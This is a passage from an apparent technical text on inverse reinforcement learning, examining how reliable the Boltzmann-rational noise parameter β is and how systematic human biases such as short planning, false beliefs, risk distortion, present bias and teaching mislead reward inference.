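| Shapes | Hierarchical Bayesian | 0.61 | 0.90 |

The hierarchical method uses information about the whole group to make each person's estimate more stable. Maximum likelihood gives unstable estimates even for a person whose β stays the same, so a low correlation does not prove that β changed. However, estimates for the real people were less stable than those for the simulated people under both methods.

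Other learning tasks give similar or lower figures. *Reliability of Decision-Making and Reinforcement Learning Computational Parameters* reports ICCs of 0.52 for sensitivity to rewards and 0.45 for sensitivity to punishments, from 47 people choosing among four options. *Reliability of gamified reinforcement learning in densely sampled longitudinal assessments* reports an ICC of 0.34 for reward sensitivity.

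β carries over poorly from one task to another. Pike, Board and colleagues (2026), in *The recoverability, reliability, and generalizability of reward processing parameters*, gave 548 people five tasks and compared the coefficients that play the role of β. The strongest correlation between two tasks was 0.23 when they fitted the tasks separately and about 0.35 when they fitted them together. Even the higher figure means that β in one task accounts for only about 12% of the variation in β in the other. A researcher who wants to interpret someone's driving should therefore not measure β with a lottery game.

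### Practice, mood and surroundings

People generally become more consistent with practice. In Schurr and colleagues' study, β rose over the weeks in both the lottery and delayed-payment tasks, although neither has a correct answer to learn. *Improving the Reliability of the Pavlovian Go/No-Go Task for Computational Psychiatry Research* reports a larger change in a task where people learn when to press a key or hold back. Sensitivity to rewards and punishments almost tripled between the first day and day 3, then levelled off.

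Part of that increase in sensitivity may be an artefact, because the learning rate for rewards fell over the same period. The first reward raises an option's estimated value by the learning rate times the sensitivity, so the effects of a higher sensitivity and a lower learning rate partly cancel. Still, a β measured on someone's first day is likely to be too low for their later behaviour. A short warm-up may not solve this, since performance on some of Schurr and colleagues' tasks kept improving well after the first few sessions.

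Mood has no consistent effect on how randomly people act. On days when people felt better, they chose more randomly between money now and money later, but made fewer random key presses in the go/no-go task.

A person's surroundings can change β without changing their preferences. *Reliability assessment of temporal discounting measures in virtual reality environments* compares choices about delayed payments in a laboratory, a neutral virtual setting and a virtual gambling setting. β was higher in the neutral virtual setting than in the other two, but the discount rate hardly changed and had an intraclass correlation coefficient of 0.91. A learner with a fixed β̂ would have attributed the more consistent choices in the neutral virtual setting to stronger preferences.

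### Hurry, fatigue and the size of the payoffs

The drift diffusion model, which uses response times as well as choices, gives a reason to expect a lower β under time pressure. It assumes that a person gathers noisy evidence until the total reaches a threshold for one option or the other. Let the evidence favour the better option at a rate of k × gap, let the noise have a variance of 1 per second, and let the thresholds lie at a and −a. Then

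P(better option) = 1 / (1 + exp(−2ak × gap))

This is the Boltzmann rule with β = 2ak. If a deadline makes a person halve the threshold a, β also halves, and someone who was right 80% of the time is now right 67% of the time. Fatigue could lower either a or k. Response times help show which one fell, because a lower threshold makes people faster and weaker evidence makes them slower.

Practice can change a person's decision threshold and the quality of their evidence at the same time. In a study by Schurr and colleagues, participants judged the direction of moving dots, and over weeks of practice their thresholds fell while their evidence improved. These changes have opposite effects on β, and accuracy rose overall.

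Scaling up the payoffs is a simple test of whether β is constant. If someone picks the better of two options 80% of the time when their payoffs differ by 1, the Boltzmann rule predicts that she will pick it 98.5% of the time when both payoffs triple. If she still picks it only 80% of the time, her β has fallen to a third of its earlier value, measured in the original units.

β can also change when the gap stays the same but the amounts grow. Schurr and colleagues modelled a task in which people judge which of two groups of coins is larger, with errors that grow in proportion to the number of coins. Suppose the typical error is 20%. A person comparing 10 coins with 12 is right 74% of the time, which means a β of 0.52 per coin. Comparing 100 coins with 102, she is right 53% of the time, and β is only 0.06 per coin. A learner that fits one β to both comparisons will be wrong about at least one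 of them.

### What a low β can mean

Suppose a woman chooses between many pairs of options that the learner scores as one unit apart, and she picks the higher-scoring one 80% of the time. The learner fits a β of about 1.39, as in the calibration example. But any of these patterns would produce the same figure:

| What explains her mistakes | Answers that differ when a pair comes up twice | "Mistakes" when no later choice can benefit |
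|---|---|---|
| Noise: she picks the worse option at random a fifth of the time | 32% | 20% |
| Wrong values: the learner's scores omit something that reverses her preference in a fifth of the pairs | 0% | 20% |
| Exploration: she tries less familiar options to learn about them | 0%, if she knows equally much both times | 0% |

A β of 1.39 describes her correctly only if the cause is noise. If the learner has assigned values that don't match what she likes, she is perfectly reliable. If she is exploring, her choices are sensible once we count what she learns from them.

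Learners often misjudge how much a person values her options because they ignore her attitude to risk. Someone who takes a certain £4 over an even chance of £10 or nothing gives up £1 on average. If she does so 80% of the time, a learner that counts only average winnings infers a β of −1.39. If money is worth its square root to her, the certain £4 is better by 0.42, and her β is about 3.3 in those units. In *Risk Averse Behavior in Generalized Matching Pennies Games*, Goeree, Holt and Palfrey (2002) found that noisy choice explained behaviour in a series of two-player games very well once they added risk aversion. Their estimates of risk aversion were stable across the games and close to those from auctions and lottery choices, which suggests that risk aversion was a real preference and not just an extra way to fit the data.

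A wrong model of planning can look like noise too. Cundy and Filan studied thousands of rounds of Wikispeedia, a game in which players try to get from one Wikipedia article to another by clicking links. Changing β hardly improved a model in which players evaluate one click at a time. Letting the modelled players also plan routes to about 150 familiar pages, such as "United States", halved the negative log-likelihood, a measure of poor fit. In the best version, players chose between plans with a β of 0.4 but carried them out with a β of 3. The model's accuracy at telling a player's true target from another page at the same distance rose only from 62% to 66% on games not used to fit the model.

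### Separating exploration from noise

Robert Wilson and colleagues designed the Horizon Task in 2014 to measure exploration. A person plays two slot machines with different average payouts. The computer chooses the first four plays, and the person then makes either one free choice or six. Only a person with six choices can use what she learns from the first one. The computer's four plays are split evenly between the machines in some games and three to one in others.

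The analysis compares first free choices. People show directed exploration if they pick the less familiar machine more often with six choices left. If both machines are equally familiar and people pick the one with the lower average more often with six choices left, researchers call it random exploration. Wang and Wilson (2026), in *Separating random and deterministic sources of computational noise in explore-exploit decisions*, found both effects in 65 students, after excluding 15 others who performed close to chance.

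Wang and Wilson then asked how much of the random exploration was really random. Without telling the students, they repeated each game's dictated plays several minutes later, so that the students faced exactly the same choice twice. If a person picks the worse machine with probability p, independently each time, her two answers differ with probability

p(1 − p) + (1 − p)p = 2p(1 − p)

The students' answers differed, but less often than this formula predicts. Wang and Wilson fitted a model with two sources of noise, one that stays the same when a game repeats and one that changes. The noise that stays the same accounted for about 14% of the variance, with a 95% interval from 5% to 29%.

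The true share is probably higher, because the method recovered only 68% of the size of the repeating noise in tests on simulated data. If the estimate from real people has the same bias, correcting for it raises the share to about 26%. Some of the remaining variance may not be random either. A student could choose differently because she remembered an earlier game or looked at the screen differently.

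Both sources of noise grew by about the same proportion when students had six choices left. Wang and Wilson suggest that reward had less influence on these choices, which amounts to a lower β. *The dynamics of explore–exploit decisions reveal a signal-to-noise mechanism for random exploration* uses the drift diffusion model to support a similar explanation. If reward had less influence, the estimated value of information would also rise, because it is measured in points of reward. Part of the apparent rise in directed exploration may therefore have the same cause.

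In IRL, a person's β can differ between the start and end of a task, even without practice or fatigue. A β measured on final choices will be too high for a demonstrator who is still trying things out.

### A procedure for checking β

These checks use a calibration reward, so that the learner knows which choices are mistakes:

1. Ask each person to make choices with several different reward gaps. Repeat some choices exactly, far enough apart that the person is unlikely to recognise them.
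2. Set aside some of the choices for testing, keeping both copies of a repeated choice together. Fit one β to the rest, then fit a separate β for each person and for each size of gap.
3. Compare the predicted and observed error rates on the choices set aside.
4. Count how often the answers to repeated choices differ, and look for anything that the recurring mistakes have in common.
5. Repeat the calibration on another day and under the conditions of the real task, including its deadlines and the number of choices still to come.

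Small samples make people look more different than they are. If everyone has a β of 1.39 and makes ten choices between two options whose rewards differ by 1, about three quarters of them will pick the better option seven, eight or nine times. The coefficients fitted to those people will range from 0.8 to 2.2. Separate coefficients are worthwhile only if they predict held-out choices better than a shared one does.

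Fitting β separately for each gap can reveal lapses, which are choices that ignore the options altogether. Suppose a person has a β of 2 but presses a key at random 10% of the time. With equal numbers of choices at each gap, the best single β is about 1.26:

| Gap | Actual error rate | Error rate predicted by β = 1.26 | β fitted to this gap alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 29% | 35% | 1.77 |
| 1 | 16% | 22% | 1.68 |
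| 3 | 5% | 2% | 0.97 |

The single β predicts too many mistakes in close decisions and too few in easy ones. A model with a separate lapse rate would fit, but that rate needs regular checking because its intraclass correlation (ICC) was 0.01 in the four-option study.

Repeating choices shows how much of a person's error is noise. Suppose a woman chooses the lower-scored option 20% of the time when the learner's scores differ by 1. If all of these mistakes were noise, her two answers to a repeated choice would differ 2 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 32% of the time, but they differ only 18% of the time. Solving 2p(1 − p) = 0.18 gives p = 0.1, so she goes against her own preference 10% of the time. If she prefers the lower-scored option in one eighth of the pairs, her total error rate is 7/8 × 10% + 1/8 × 90% = 20%. Her β is then ln 9, or about 2.2, and the learner should find out what is different about those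 pairs. It takes about 45 repeated pairs for 18% to lie two standard errors below 32%.

The expected rate of differing answers has to be calculated separately for easy and hard choices, as Wang and Wilson did. If a person never errs on half the choices and errs 40% of the time on the other half, the overall error rate is 20%. Pure noise would then make 24% of repeated answers differ. Calculating from the overall rate would give 32% instead, which would wrongly suggest that some of the errors repeat.

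Each result has a different consequence for a fixed coefficient:

| Result | What to do |
|---|---|
| One β predicts the choices set aside, and repeated answers differ as often as noise predicts | Use one β̂ for this task |
| Separate coefficients for each person predict better | Give each person their own β̂ |
| β falls as the gap grows | Add a lapse rate, or let the noise depend on the size of the payoffs |
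| β changes with practice, deadlines or surroundings | Recalibrate under the conditions of use |
| The same mistakes keep recurring | Correct the values or the model of planning before fitting β again |
| Mistakes disappear when no choices remain | Include the value of information, or use only final choices |

Repeating choices is useful even when people pursue their own goals and nobody knows the reward. If pairs of answers to the same two-option choice differ 18% of the time, β times the reward gap between the options is about 2.2, whichever option the person prefers. If a learner's β̂ and inferred reward give a very different product, its model is wrong, even if it fits the person's overall choices well.

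## Systematic errors in human demonstrations

Observing a person make the same choice repeatedly can show that their mistakes recur, but not why. Researchers who watched people do multi-step tasks found several kinds of recurring mistake. In a Boltzmann-rational model, any positive β makes the better of two options more likely, so if the learner has the right values and the right choice set, no positive β can explain people usually choosing the worse one.

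### Looking only a few moves ahead

Suppose a walker reaches a fork. One street has a café on its first block, worth 2 to her. The other has nothing for four blocks and then a garden worth 5. If she considers only the next three blocks, she goes to the café every time. A Boltzmann-rational walker with β = 1 would go there 5% of the time.

*Expertise increases planning depth in human gameplay* (van Opheusden, Kuperwajs and colleagues, 2023) used a board game to measure how far ahead people plan. Two players take turns placing pieces on a 4-by-9 grid, and the first to get four in a row wins. The researchers fitted a model that scores each position by counting patterns of pieces, searches through promising continuations and drops those that look bad. The model also leaves out some patterns at random. Its planning depth is the length of the sequence of best moves the search finds.

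Thirty people played against computer opponents in five sessions. Their estimated planning depth rose by about 0.26 moves per session, or one move from the first session to the last, and they overlooked fewer patterns. Their playing strength rose by 90 points on the Elo scale used in chess. The researchers attribute 36 of those points to deeper planning and 46 to better attention. Planning depth also rose by almost one move among 1,000 users of a mobile app over their first 100 games.

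A Boltzmann model with optimal Q-values would score each move as a win, a draw or a loss under perfect play. Without discounting, it gives every winning move the same probability, whether the win is one move away or ten, so the difficulty of foreseeing a win doesn't affect how often it predicts mistakes. The search model predicted people's choices better than a model that always makes a correct move and breaks ties at random, which is the Boltzmann rule with an infinite β. Lowering β would give incorrect moves some probability without changing which moves rank first.

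Extra thinking time changed the kind of mistakes people made. Another 30 people played with limits of 5, 10 or 20 seconds per move. With more time, they planned deeper but overlooked more patterns, and they did not play measurably better. A β fitted to the quality of their moves would have stayed about the same despite this change.

The best-fitting search depth was four to six moves, more than players reported and more than earlier studies found. The estimate falls if the model stops searching once its choice is unlikely to change, so the finding that depth increases with practice is better established than the depth itself. The estimate also describes people who had practised. *People use fast and flat simulation to reason about new games* represents an expert with a search of about five moves, and compares this with a simpler model of how people reason about an unfamiliar game.

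However, how far people plan ahead varies with the problem. *Adaptive planning depth in human problem-solving* sorts problems by how many steps someone must look ahead to solve them, from one to eight. In every group, a planner that looked exactly that many steps ahead best matched people's first plans. A learner that assumes the same short horizon for every problem will therefore underestimate people on problems that require looking further ahead.

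Large losses can also stop people from exploring a sequence of actions any further, according to a 2012 finding by Huys and colleagues cited in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making* (Kim, Jeong and colleagues, 2026). For example, suppose one route loses 5 points at the start and gains 8 later, while an alternative gains 1. Someone who gives up on the route at the initial loss always takes the alternative, but a Boltzmann-rational person with β = 1 would take it only 12% of the time.

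The tasks in Kim and colleagues' own study more closely resemble the demonstrations that IRL uses. In one, 52 people steered a figure across a simulated road, and in the other, 47 people overtook cars on a simulated highway. The researchers compared a standard IRL method, which assumes unlimited foresight, with a model that varies its foresight with the situation. On maps and traffic scenarios not used for fitting, the varying-foresight model correctly predicted 64.7% of actions in the first task, compared with 54.9% for the standard method, and 71.8% in the second, compared with 62.9%.

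These results support the idea that people have limited foresight in fast, continuous tasks, but the two percentages alone do not isolate its effect. The new model blended four policies and fitted the blend directly to people's actions, while the standard method had a single policy, so some of the improvement could come from this extra flexibility.

### False beliefs about the controls

People can also plan well with a wrong idea of what their actions do. For example, a pilot landing a spacecraft that falls at speed v has to start braking at a height of v²/(2a), where a is the rate at which the engine slows it. If she underestimates gravity and so believes that a is 4 when it is really 2, she starts braking at v²/8, half the height she needs, and hits the ground at 71% of her original speed.

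A player who makes a mistake because of a false belief will repeat it on every attempt until she revises that belief. A Boltzmann-rational player, by contrast, would make serious mistakes less often than minor ones. If braking a spacecraft too early only wastes some fuel but braking too late wrecks it, such a player would brake too early more often than too late.

In *Where Do You Think You're Going?*, Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018) developed a way to infer a person's beliefs about the effects of their actions. The person performs tasks whose rewards the learner knows. The learner then uses the soft-value model to search for the transition probabilities under which the person's actions are most likely. It uses those probabilities to interpret the person's behaviour in a task whose goal it does not know.

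A single known task may not be enough to infer what a person believes their actions do, because the person's behavior would also fit a belief that every action leads straight to the goal. Reddy and colleagues therefore used several tasks. They also tried allowing only beliefs in which the person mistakes one available action's effect for another's.

In their simulated tests, the estimated beliefs became more accurate as the number of known tasks grew. Standard IRL failed to recover the reward from demonstrators with false beliefs, but recovered it accurately when given the beliefs their method had learned. Estimating beliefs and rewards together worked better than acting at random, but much worse than learning the beliefs first. These tests checked the algorithm but not its assumptions about people, since the simulated demonstrators acted near-optimally on their false beliefs, just as the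 method assumes.

In the human test, 12 people played Lunar Lander, a game in which the player fires a main engine and two side thrusters to land between two flags. They crashed often, and their actions would have made more sense in a slower version of the game. On a scale from 1 to 7, they gave an average rating of 6.42 to the statement that they understood how to complete the task, but only 2.75 to the statement that the game carried out their intended actions.

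Reddy and colleagues then added an assistant that used the inferred beliefs. For each key press, the assistant worked out where the player expected the lander to go and chose the action that would actually take it there. Players made significantly more successful landings and crashed significantly less often. Their rating of whether the game carried out their intended actions rose to 5.25.

The improvement is consistent with players having false beliefs, but slow reactions could also explain it. A player who reacts late may also act as if the game were slower than it is. The assistant reduced the lander's average speed by 30%, which would help such a player whatever she believed about gravity.

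### Distorted handling of risk

The previous chapter's example of a certain £4 treated caution about risk as a preference that the learner had left out. Prospect theory, which Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky developed, adds distortions in how people treat probabilities. It raises amounts to a power below 1, which makes differences between large amounts count for less, and usually gives losses more weight than equal gains. It also replaces a probability p with

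w(p) = p^g / (p^g + (1 − p)^g)^(1/g)

In prospect theory, people give small probabilities too much weight when the probability-weighting parameter g is below 1. In 1992 Tversky and Kahneman estimated g at 0.61 for gains, so a 5% chance of winning counts as about 13%. They also estimated that the subjective value of a gain grows as the amount raised to the power 0.88, and that losses count 2.25 times as much as equal gains.

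In *When Humans Aren't Optimal*, Kwon, Biyik and colleagues (2020) put these distorted values into the Boltzmann rule and compared the result with the ordinary rule. They asked 30 people online to imagine approaching a yellow light in a rental car. Running a red light would cost $500, while stopping would mean returning the car late and paying a different fine. On average, accelerating was the better choice if the light turned red 5% of the time, and stopping was better if it turned red 95% of the time.

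Most people stopped in both cases. With a 5% chance of a red light, the ordinary Boltzmann rule predicts that at least half will accelerate, whatever the value of β. Under Tversky and Kahneman's estimates, a 5% risk of losing $500 feels as bad as a certain loss of about $41, although the average loss is $25. Stopping would then seem worthwhile even if the fine for returning late were somewhat above $25.

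However, some of these choices may not have been errors. In one version of the question, people did not know the probability of a red light. They may also have disliked the danger of running one, which the fines do not include. When Kwon and colleagues made one action much better on average than the other, people chose it in 93% of trials. The apparent errors therefore occurred mostly in close decisions.

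In another task, people worked with a robot to build a tower of cups. A stable tower always earned 20 points. An unstable one earned 105 points if it stood, but it collapsed 80% of the time, so it earned 21 on average. Most of the 50 online participants chose the stable tower, and ten people in a laboratory chose it in 75% of trials. The ordinary Boltzmann rule again predicts that people would choose the unstable tower at least half the time.

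Prospect theory fitted these choices much better, but this is weaker evidence than it seems, because Kwon and colleagues compared the two models on the same choices they had fitted them to, and the prospect-theory model had five more adjustable parameters. With Tversky and Kahneman's original estimates, the unstable tower has a distorted value of 15.7 and the stable one 14.0, so the theory would have wrongly predicted a preference for the unstable tower. The choices are good evidence that people were cautious about risk, but not that prospect theory explains why.

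A smaller experiment tested the models on routes through mazes. Each maze had two versions with the same walls and different rewards. Players could see both versions and knew they had a 95% chance of being in the first. For each of 17 players, Kwon and colleagues fitted the models to the player's choices in one maze and used them to predict the player's route through another. The prospect-theory model predicted the new routes better (p < 0.05).

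Two of the choices went in opposite directions:

| What most players chose | What they gave up | Players |
|---|---|---|
| A 5% chance of 25, worth 1.25 on average | A certain 2 | 12 of 17 |
| At least 0.9, with a 5% chance of 0.1 more | 1.6, with a 5% chance of losing 10 | 15 of 17 |

In the second row, the option most players rejected was worth just over 1 on average, more than the cautious one they chose. If the players had chosen by tossing coins, at least 12 of them would have taken the gamble in the first row about 7% of the time, so that result alone is not decisive. At least 15 would have made the cautious choice in the second row about 0.1% of the time.

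This time, Tversky and Kahneman's estimates predict both choices without adjustment. The whole-trajectory likelihood, which overvalues gambles, predicts the first choice but not the second. The players had two minutes per maze, so rough calculation may explain some of their choices, but random errors alone would not make 15 of 17 people choose the option with the lower average.

### Preferences that reverse over time

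Suppose a woman has to fill in a form by Friday. Doing it on Monday would take 4 units of effort, and the effort required rises by 1 unit for each day she waits. She gives today's effort its full weight but any later effort only 70%. On Monday she compares 4 units now with 0.7 × 5 = 3.5 tomorrow, so she decides to do it on Tuesday. On Tuesday she compares 5 with 0.7 × 6 = 4.2 and puts it off again. She ends up doing it on Friday, when it takes 8 units.

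If someone had asked her on Sunday, she would have picked Monday, because all five days were still in the future and carried the same weight. This change of preference as the moment approaches is called present bias. A Boltzmann-rational person with β = 1 who weighs all days equally would wait on any given day 27% of the time, and four days in a row only 0.5% of the time. An ordinary discount factor does not produce the reversal either, because the relative weight of one day and the next stays the same as time passes.

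As Reddy and colleagues note, economists have modelled procrastination as rational behaviour by someone who gives future costs too little weight compared with immediate ones. In *Working over Time* (2015), Ned Augenblick, Muriel Niederle and Charles Sprenger tested for this present bias by asking people to divide tedious tasks between two dates, first in advance and again when the earlier date arrived. People showed considerably more present bias in these decisions about work than in decisions about money.

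A researcher cannot detect such a reversal from a single choice between money now and more money later, since someone who is steadily impatient may also take the money now. The researcher has to offer the same choice at two different times. The size of the effect may not carry over from work spread over days or weeks to a demonstration lasting a few minutes, which gives people less opportunity to postpone an unpleasant step.

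### Showing someone what to do

A demonstrator may deliberately take an inefficient route because she knows someone is learning from her. Ho, Littman and colleagues (2016), in *Showing versus Doing*, tested this with 60 people online, excluding one for missing data. Participants moved through a grid with three possible goals. One group earned a bonus for reaching the right goal. The other group's bonus depended on the task performance of a partner who saw their moves but did not know the goal.

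For two of the goals, people who were showing the task approached from the side that best distinguished the goal from the others in 1.82 of 3 trials on average, compared with 1.05 for people who were just doing the task. When two routes to a goal are equally long, a Boltzmann model with optimal Q-values gives them the same probability, whether or not anyone is watching.

Another 60 people took part in a second experiment with coloured tiles, and the researchers excluded two of them. Each of three colours was either safe or took away 2 points. People who were just doing the task took efficient routes to the goal, while those demonstrating it visited a greater variety of safe colours and sometimes went back and forth between them. A model of teaching fit the demonstrators' routes better than a model of doing the task, even though the researchers allowed more randomness in the model of doing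 the task.

The detours make sense once we count their effect on the observer. *Communication in Action* (Ho, Cushman and colleagues, 2020) describes a demonstrator with goals about both the world and the observer's beliefs. *Literal or Pedagogic Human?* (Milli and Dragan, 2019) uses a model in which each step earns its ordinary reward plus a bonus for raising the probability the learner assigns to the true reward function. Under this combined reward, walking back and forth across safe tiles can be worth the extra steps.

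Milli and Dragan use the example of a person walking to a goal to show how a learner can misread such behaviour. The learner does not know whether walking on the grass is allowed and initially considers both possibilities equally likely. If it is allowed, someone who is just doing the task takes the grass or the pavement equally often, while a teacher always takes the grass to show that it is allowed. If it is forbidden, both take the pavement.

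Now suppose the person takes the pavement. The probability that grass is allowed falls to 1/3 for a learner that assumes she is just doing the task, and to zero for a learner that assumes she is teaching. If she was just doing the task, the second learner may be wrongly certain that grass is not allowed. If she was teaching, the first learner's estimate has moved in the right direction, but not as far as it could have.

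Milli and Dragan prove that this asymmetry holds whenever the person and the learner share the same payoff. They call a learner literal if it assumes that people are just doing the task, and pedagogic if it assumes that they are teaching. The proof has two steps:

1. With a literal learner, a teacher does at least as well as someone who is just doing the task, because the teacher chooses actions to help that learner.
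2. With someone who is just doing the task, a literal learner does at least as well as a pedagogic one, because it has the right model of that person.

Treating a demonstrator who is teaching as one who is only doing the task is therefore never worse than the reverse. The first step of the argument assumes that people's attempts to teach help the learner, but some attempts don't.

Milli and Dragan then gave each learner the routes from the coloured-tile experiment and had it pick the correct reward function from eight candidates. As the theory predicts, the pedagogic learner did significantly worse with people who were just doing the task than the literal learner did with people who were teaching. More surprisingly, when people were teaching, the literal learner did slightly better than the pedagogic one, although this difference was not significant.

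One explanation is that some people who are asked to teach don't teach the way the model predicts. The teaching model fit better than the model of doing for only 70% of the people in the teaching group. When Milli and Dragan simulated a group with this mixture, the pedagogic learner's accuracy fell to 90%, while the literal learner's hardly changed. But the pedagogic learner was still more accurate than the literal learner, so real teachers must differ from the model in other ways too.

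The teaching model predicted the teachers' actions better than the model of doing, yet using it did not improve inference. Milli and Dragan show how this can happen with a numerical example that has two possible rewards and nine demonstrations. Their printed calculation has an extra factor of 2/3, which would reverse the result, but the corrected numbers support their claim. But the example depends on a wrong prior, because the learner starts with even odds although six of the nine demonstrations come from the same reward. With a prior of two to one in favor of that reward, the model that predicts actions better would also give better inference.

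It helps to record what demonstrators believe about their audience. If nobody knows whether they were trying to teach, it is safer to assume they were only trying to do the task.

### When the demonstrator is a program

Researchers often test methods on demonstrations from a trained program, because these are easy to produce and the true reward is known. Orsini and colleagues (2021) examined this practice in *What Matters for Adversarial Imitation Learning?*, training more than 500,000 agents on human and synthetic demonstrations while varying over 50 design choices. They concluded that synthetic demonstrations are a poor substitute for human ones, and that methods tested only on synthetic data may perform poorly on human demonstrations.

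Adding random mistakes to a program's behaviour does not reproduce the systematic errors people make. A program that plans perfectly but errs at random 20% of the time still has an accurate model of its controls and does not systematically miss distant rewards. A more realistic synthetic demonstrator needs human-like limits.

The four-in-a-row model has some of these limits. Van Opheusden and colleagues showed 30 people who knew the game short sequences of moves, about nine on average, and asked whether humans or the model had played them. The participants were right 55.4% of the time, where chance was 50%. This is encouraging for tests in that game, although longer sequences might reveal differences.

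### Which errors average out

More demonstrations help when mistakes are random. If a woman picks the worse of two options 25% of the time, independently each time, the majority of five choices is wrong about 10% of the time and the majority of 25 choices less than 1% of the time. If a bias makes her pick the worse option 75% of the time, the majority of five is wrong about 90% of the time and the majority of 25 more than 99% of the time. Even a bias too weak to change the majority leaves the learner with the wrong estimate of how strongly she prefers the better option.

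Collecting demonstrations from more people is a different remedy from collecting more from one person. It can cancel a false belief if as many people overestimate gravity as underestimate it, but not if most people make the same mistake. The two remedies work as follows:

| Departure | More from the same person | More people | What can reduce it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Randomly overlooked patterns | Averages out | Averages out | Practice |
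| Short planning | Remains | Remains if the consequence is too distant for most people | Practice, or a task with nearer consequences |
| False belief about the controls | Remains until the person corrects it | Averages out only if beliefs err equally in both directions | Clear feedback, or controls that match the belief |
| Distorted handling of risk | Remains | Remains if most people lean the same way | Choices with certain outcomes |
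| Present bias | Remains | Remains if most people share it | Asking for a commitment in advance |
| Teaching | Remains, but carries useful information | Remains, but carries useful information | Telling people whether anyone will learn from them |

The first row is based on the assumption that people overlook each pattern less than half the time. In the five-session experiment, the estimated rate was about 20%.

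With enough data, a learner can look for predictable errors without asking anyone to repeat a choice. *Using deep neural networks as a guide for modeling human planning* trains networks on a large set of four-in-a-row games to estimate the noise ceiling, the best accuracy any model could reach given the randomness in people's moves. If a demonstrator model falls well short of that ceiling, some of the behaviour it treats as noise is predictable. A network given only the board as input cannot separate lasting differences between players from noise, so the ceiling for a model of one player may be higher.

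## What happens when a biased person is modelled as a noisy one

In the previous chapter, a walker who looked only three blocks ahead chose a café worth 2 on the first block over a garden worth 5 on the fifth. Suppose a learner sees her do this five times. It knows what the café is worth to her, and it starts with equal odds on the garden being worth 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 or 5. If it treats her as Boltzmann-rational, a garden worth g gives each visit to the café a probability of

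1 / (1 + exp(β̂ × (g − 2)))

With β̂ = 1, the five visits lower the probability of the true value from 17% to about one in three million. The learner now assigns most of its probability to the garden being worthless to her. If it had to take her to one of the two places, it would choose the café, and she would lose 3.

A learner that knew how far ahead she looks would learn nothing from these visits, because she would go to the café whatever the garden was worth. Its probability for the true value would stay at 17%. We can compare learners by their log loss, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability they give to the true reward. Lower is better, and a learner that ignores the walker scores ln 6, or about 1.8:

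| β̂ | Probability that the garden is worth 5 | Log loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (no inference) | 17% | 1.8 |
| 0.1 | 7.8% | 2.5 |
| 1 | 0.00003% | 15.0 |
| 10 | practically 0 | 150.7 |

Every positive β̂ gives a worse result than ignoring the demonstrator. Lowering β̂ only makes the learner approach the wrong answer more slowly, and further visits would worsen the results in every row except the top one.

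### Biases as changes to the Bellman equation

In *Human irrationality*, Lawrence Chan, Andrew Critch and Anca Dragan tested many mismatches of this kind. They started from the Bellman equation, which is the earlier definition of Q* rewritten for the value of a state:

V(s) = max_a Σ_s′ T(s, a, s′) × (R(s, a, s′) + γ V(s′))

Changing one part of the equation at a time produces a different bias:

| Part | Bias | Change |
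|---|---|---|
| Maximum | Noise | Average over the actions, using Boltzmann probabilities |
| T | Illusion of control | Raise each probability to the power n and rescale |
| T | Optimism or pessimism | Give more weight to good outcomes, or to bad ones |
| R | Loss aversion and dulled sensitivity to large amounts | Take logarithms of rewards and multiply losses by a constant |
| Sum of present and future | Extremal bias, or caring mostly about the peak | Replace the sum with a maximum |
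| γ | Short-sightedness | Lower γ, stop after h steps, or discount hyperbolically |

The researchers built 20 random MDPs with ten states and two actions each. Three states carried rewards, and each reward could take four values, giving 4³ = 64 possible reward functions. A simulated person with one of the biases acted for 3, 15 or 30 steps, and the learner then computed its exact posterior over all 64 reward functions. Without any inference, its log loss would have been ln 64, or about 4.2.

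When the learner treated everyone as Boltzmann-rational with β̂ = 10, its log loss was far higher than when it used the correct bias, and in some cases the learner did worse than the prior. Using the wrong model did much more harm than the biases did when the learner knew about them. All the simulated people except the noisy planner always take the action that looks best to them, so they repeat their mistakes. A learner with a high β̂ treats every repetition as strong evidence.

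Log loss can exaggerate the practical damage. A learner that is almost certain the rewards are twice their true size has a very high log loss, but it would still choose the right actions. The results for the random MDPs therefore show that the learner can become confident in the wrong reward function, but not how much reward it would lose by acting on it.

The learner could avoid most of this harm with an imperfect model. In many cases it did much better than the Boltzmann learner when it assumed the right type of bias with the wrong strength. It also did better when it assumed one form of short-sightedness, such as a fixed planning horizon, and the demonstrator had another, such as a low discount factor. For the walker at the fork, a learner that assumed any horizon from one to four blocks would avoid the earlier mistake, because the garden is more than four blocks away, but a learner that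 assumed five blocks would still make it.

### When a known bias reveals more than perfect choice

Some biased people are easier to learn from than perfect planners, provided the learner knows the bias. Chan and colleagues prove this with an example with one state and two actions, where one action earns a positive whole-number reward and the other earns nothing. A perfect chooser always takes the rewarded action, whatever the size of the reward, but a learner who knows β can infer the size from a Boltzmann-rational person's error rate. The researchers also construct new environments where knowing the size would be useful because the best action depends on it.

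The proof assumes that the learner is given the person's exact choice probabilities. With β = 1, a person makes about 12 mistakes in 100,000 choices if the reward is 9, and about 5 if it is 10. Telling these two rewards apart would take roughly 100,000 observations.

A short-sighted planner can reveal its preferences much faster than a perfect one. In a 5-by-5 grid of ice with holes, a perfect planner took the same detour to a reward of 4 whether a nearer reward was worth 1 or nothing. A planner that looked only five steps ahead went for the nearer reward when it was worth 1, so its route showed whether that reward had any value.

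In the random MDPs, every bias except the distorted rewards had at least one strength at which 30 steps of behaviour revealed more than perfect planning did. However, the comparison used each bias at its best strength, so the result does not show that biases are informative at the strengths found in people. For example, the best setting for "illusion of control" was n = 0.1, which describes the opposite error of believing that outcomes are more random than they are.

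Chan and colleagues repeated the test with a simulated driver merging between two cars. The driver planned 3, 5 or 7 steps ahead, took one step and planned again. The learner knew the planning horizon and compared four possible weights on keeping to a target speed. A separate method estimated all the reward weights directly:

| Planning horizon | Log loss | Similarity of estimated weights to the true ones | Return from optimising the estimate |
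|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.690 | 0.999 | 0.939 |
| 5 | 0.824 | 0.940 | 0.981 |
| 7 | 1.383 | 0.350 | 0.856 |

A perfect score in the last two columns is 1. Ignoring the driver would give a log loss of ln 4, or 1.386, so the learner gained almost nothing from the driver with the longest horizon. That driver merged between the cars under all four rewards. Drivers with shorter horizons drove off the road to overtake the car in front if the reward put enough weight on speed.

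The log losses match those expected if the behaviour only divides the four rewards into two groups. The expected log loss is ln 2, or 0.693, if the groups are two pairs, and ¾ ln 3, or 0.824, if one reward is separated from the other three. The shorter horizons therefore seem to have helped by producing one visible difference in behaviour, and a task without such a difference might show no benefit.

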